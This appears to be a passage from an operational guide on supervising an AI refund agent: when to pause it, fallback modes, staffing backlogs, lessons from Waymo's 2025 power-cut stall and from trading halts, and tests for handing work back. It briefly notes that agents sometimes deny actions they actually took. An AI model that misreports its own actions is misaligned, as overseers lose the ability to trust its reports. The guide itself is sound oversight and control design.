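When an alarm goes off, the agent may have sent a refund but not yet marked the order as refunded. If the retailer cuts it off at that point, an employee who picks up the request later will see an unpaid claim and pay it again. The retailer should therefore stop the agent from starting new requests, then decide separately whether to finish or undo the ones in progress.

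An ordinary refund is usually safe to finish. If each takes two minutes, the agent rarely has more than one or two open, and a wrong one costs $60. But a retailer that has wrongly paid 300 of 800 kettle buyers in a bulk refund should stop there, even though this leaves its records in a mess, because finishing would mean another 500 wrong payments. The limit of one refund per order should apply to staff too, so that the payment system rejects a second payment for the same claim.

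### Narrower modes and handover notes

The retailer seldom needs to turn the agent off completely.

| Mode | What the agent still does | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Partial | Settles requests that the change doesn't affect | The return window shrinks, and software can pick out the affected orders by age |
| Lower cap | Pays refunds up to $50 | Errors rise to about 8% across all kinds of requests |
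| Propose only | Recommends a decision for staff to approve | Nobody knows which requests the change affects |
| Read only | Collects missing details and tells customers about the delay | The order system returns wrong data |

Using "propose only" when in doubt sends 333 requests a day to staff who can review 50, so most customers will wait. The partial mode is much better if somebody can work out which requests the change affects.

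Staff also need a handover note that states what the customer wants, what the agent looked up and when, what it has done, and why it stopped. The list of completed actions should come from the payment system, since agents sometimes claim not to have taken an action that they took. As in the side-by-side trial, staff should not see the agent's recommendation until they have made their own decision. If good notes cut a review from nine minutes to six, the same staff can handle 75 requests a day instead of 50.

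The retailer should give waiting customers a realistic date. It should also tell the policy team and the IT department, who may know the cause, and any team whose agent uses the same systems.

### How the backlog grows

Suppose the carrier's records become unreliable, and the share of requests that the agent passes to staff rises from 5% to 40%, or from 17 a day to 133. Staff review 50 of them, so the backlog grows by 83 a day. In general,

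daily growth = 333 × abstention rate − 50

The backlog starts to grow once the agent passes more than 15% of requests to staff. After the disturbance, staff can do only about 33 extra reviews a day, so they need two and a half days to clear the backlog from each bad day.

| Abstention rate | Cases passed per day | Backlog after a week | Time to clear it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17 | None | None |
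| 15% | 50 | None | None |
| 25% | 83 | About 230 | 7 days |
| 40% | 133 | About 580 | 17 to 18 days |
| 100% | 333 | About 1,980 | 2 months |

These figures assume staff drop their 20 daily audits. If they keep auditing, the backlog after a week at 40% is about 720 cases, and clearing it takes nearly eight weeks.

A company therefore needs more people when work is volatile, which is also when the agent is least useful. A company with several agents can't count on moving staff between them either, because one fault in a shared order system will affect them all on the same day.

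The retailer can shorten the recovery by letting the repaired agent recheck the waiting cases. At 40%, only about one case in eight is one the agent would have passed to staff anyway. If the carrier corrects its records, the agent can settle most of the 580 cases, leaving about 70 that staff can clear in two days of spare time. Staff can therefore concentrate on urgent cases during the disturbance and let the others wait. This won't work if the cause was a wave of fraud, because those claims will be just as doubtful next week.

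Many of the cases may also raise the same question. If forty requests each show two delivery dates, one employee can decide which date counts, and software can apply the answer to all forty.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

Waymo's driverless taxis had the same staffing problem during the power cut of December 20, 2025, when their requests for confirmation at dark traffic signals backed up. Waymo (2026) gives the timeline in a filing to its California regulator. Some signals were dark by noon, and the cars coped well for several hours. At about 3 PM the company began to call some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 PM requests rose far above the usual level, and cars sat at intersections waiting for answers. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 PM.

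Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though some were due to ordinary traffic. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, but SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the power cut.

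Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that about 70 people were on duty worldwide to answer these requests in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. One person for 43 cars is enough if the cars need help at different times, but during the power cut hundreds needed it in the same hour. Outsiders can't tell how much spare capacity Waymo normally has. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered a senator's questions about remote assistance disclosed how often its staff step in.

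Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. That seems mostly right. Asking for confirmation is sensible for one uncertain car, but it was a poor fallback for a whole fleet. The cars also blocked each other. A commentary from Stanford CIS points out that clearing the gridlock could mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

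Stopping every car at 5 PM would probably have made things worse, because a car that stops in a traffic lane blocks the road and may have a passenger inside. At a city hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo manager said the company did not cancel trips in progress because its protocol is to get riders safely to their destinations. Once it suspended the service, Waymo had the cars pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. But it could have refused new trips earlier while letting existing ones finish. Waymo said at the hearing that the power company's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic, which helps explain why it waited.

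Communication with the city went badly too. Emergency officials called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one official spent 53 minutes on hold. California now requires companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, and lets officials order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes.

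Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars don't need to ask for help at each dark signal, as one of its directors explains in Wang (2026), *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Notifying the fleet is a better remedy than hiring alone because it removes most of the requests, but it only helps with dark signals. On July 4, 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks show stranded dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026).

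That November, Waymo announced a pause in the Bay Area before a forecast storm, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). A planned stop is much easier because cars can finish their trips and nobody has to ask for help. When the retailer knows the date of a policy change, it can likewise hold the affected requests from that morning until it has updated and tested the agent.

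### Do trading halts calm markets?

US stock exchanges have used automatic halts since the crash of 1987. When the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% in a day, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% triggers another pause, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* notes that the mechanism had halted the market only once, in 1997, before it did so on four days in March 2020.

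A pause gives people time to read the news and buyers time to come forward. The main objection is the "magnet effect", in which traders who see a halt approaching sell faster to get out before it begins. If this effect is strong, a halt rule speeds up a panic.

The four trading halts of March 2020 offer some evidence on both sides. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, published by the exchanges' own trade body, found that selling pressure eased after trading resumed, and that traders held back just before the halts instead of rushing to sell. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices became more volatile immediately after reopening, although trading volume rose and people bought more of the hardest-hit stocks. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they approached the threshold, which is consistent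 with a magnet effect. But on three of the four days, prices then stayed near 7% down for most of the day. On the fourth, March 16, the market later fell almost twice as far.

Prices can also fall faster because the news is getting worse, and nobody knows how those four days would have gone without halts. BloombergQuint's *Do ‘Circuit Breakers’ Calm Markets or Panic Them?* says academic work generally finds halts prudent but offers little evidence that they reduce later volatility or panic selling, which is a fair reading of a small sample.

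China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% move and closed the market for the day after 7%. Within four trading days, the market had triggered both halts twice and lost more than 10%, and the authorities suspended the rule. The two thresholds were probably too close together. After the first pause, the market could fall only two more percentage points before closing for the day, compared with 13 in the United States.

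The retailer faces a mild version of the magnet effect. If it announces on Monday that lost-parcel claims will need proof from Friday, fraudsters will send their claims by Thursday. It should apply a fraud check at once and explain it to customers when they make a claim. But it should not copy the automatic restart. Traders can use a 15-minute pause to reconsider, but an agent with an outdated policy will repeat its mistake when it restarts.

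### Bainbridge's ironies

These fallbacks all assume that people can still do the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this becomes less likely as automation improves. Designers leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, and also ask them to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people lose skills they don't use, and even a motivated person can't watch closely for rare events for much more than half an hour. An operator who takes over also needs time to work out what is happening. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

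She also observed that the first people to supervise a machine are often those who used to do the job by hand. Their successors won't have that experience. At the retailer, last month's reviewers have checked thousands of ordinary refunds, while someone hired next year may see only the 5% that the agent couldn't resolve. If the agent stops, that person will face hundreds of ordinary requests with little idea of what one looks like.

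Recent medical studies support her concern about both skill and attention. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that after four Polish clinics introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies, experienced doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4% before the introduction. The study was observational, so a change in workload or patients could explain part of the drop. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), very experienced radiologists classified about 82% of mammograms correctly when a supposed AI system suggested the right category, but only about 46% when it suggested a wrong one.

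Some skills fade faster than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. Their hand-flying was mostly sound, but many had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and working out what to do next. Refund staff will probably forget how to spot suspicious claims long before they forget how to issue a payment.

### Practice, reserves or slower service

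| Remedy | Cost to the retailer | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Practice: staff decide some ordinary requests themselves | Almost nothing beyond the audits | Doesn't add capacity |
| Permanent reserve: enough staff for 83 more reviews a day | About $121,000 a year | They have little to do in most weeks |
| Borrowed reserve: trained employees from other departments | About $9,300 for four bad weeks, plus training | Other departments may be busy at the same time |
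| Slower service: some requests wait | No direct cost | Customers wait, and some refunds have legal deadlines |

Practice gives the most benefit for the effort. If staff decide each of their 20 daily audit cases before seeing what the agent did, the audits also give them practice on ordinary requests.

A permanent reserve would use up nearly half of the roughly $260,000 a year that the capped agent saves, so it makes little sense for refunds. It makes more sense where waiting is dangerous. A bill in the California Legislature would require one remote assistant for every five driverless passenger vehicles. At that ratio, the 829 cars in San Francisco would have needed about 166 assistants if they had all been running at once, more than twice as many as Waymo later reported for its whole fleet. With a fixed ratio, though, companies would pay idle staff on quiet days and could still have too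 few if every car needed help within the same few minutes.

The retailer should therefore start with practice and slower service, and train some employees from elsewhere in the company to help during long disturbances. Those employees also need regular practice, or their knowledge of company policy will be out of date when they are called in.

### When the agent can have the work back

Someone has to find out what changed before the work goes back to the agent. A fall in errors is not enough, because the cause may return. If the carrier has started to record deliveries differently, the retailer adds this to its dependency list, writes a new condition into the agent's operating limits, and checks that software can detect when the condition fails.

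Next, the agent has to show that it can work under the new conditions. Suppose the return window has shrunk and staff have taken over the affected tenth of requests, about 33 a day. The agent can decide the same requests under the new policy without issuing refunds, and after six days the retailer has about 200 of its decisions to compare with the staff's. These 33 requests and the usual 17 fill the staff's day, so the retailer has to pay overtime or borrow staff to keep up its audits.

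The retailer might return these requests to the agent if the agent makes no more than 7 errors in 200 decisions, or 3.5%. An agent with a true error rate of 3% passes about 75% of the time, while one at the break-even rate of 6.7% passes only about 4% of the time. The caps on payments have to stay because the test is too small to rule out rare, serious errors. By the rule of three, even 200 perfect decisions would only put the rate of serious errors below 1.5%.

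The retailer sets a stricter threshold for returning work to the agent than the 6.7% at which it takes work away. If it used 6.7% for both and the true rate stayed at 6.7%, the rate in a weekly sample of 140 decisions would exceed the threshold in about half of the weeks by chance, so control would switch about every two weeks. Each switch brings half-finished cases, new instructions for staff and another chance of error. Under the stricter test, an agent that hadn't improved would get these requests back by luck only about once in 25 attempts.

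The retailer should then restore the agent's autonomy in steps. For the first week, the agent might settle half of the affected requests while staff spend most of their daily audits on its decisions. The retailer should also release waiting cases in batches. If the fix is wrong, a first batch of 50 could cost up to $3,000, compared with nearly $35,000 for all 580 at once.

Waymo's freeway service shows how returning work to an agent can fail. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and resumed them later that year. On November 5, three of its cars entered a closed section of Highway 101. Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV said in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public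 Safety’* (2026) that the incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo must show that its fixes work before the DMV lifts the restriction. Its cars still carry passengers on surface streets, and it is testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so it can collect new evidence without relying on the cars alone.

A strict test costs less when the retailer has taken back only the affected work. Keeping 33 requests a day with staff costs about $73 a day more than letting a sound agent settle them. If a sound agent fails the test by bad luck, staff keep those requests for another six days, which costs the retailer about $440 extra. If staff had taken back every refund, the extra six days would cost about $4,400.
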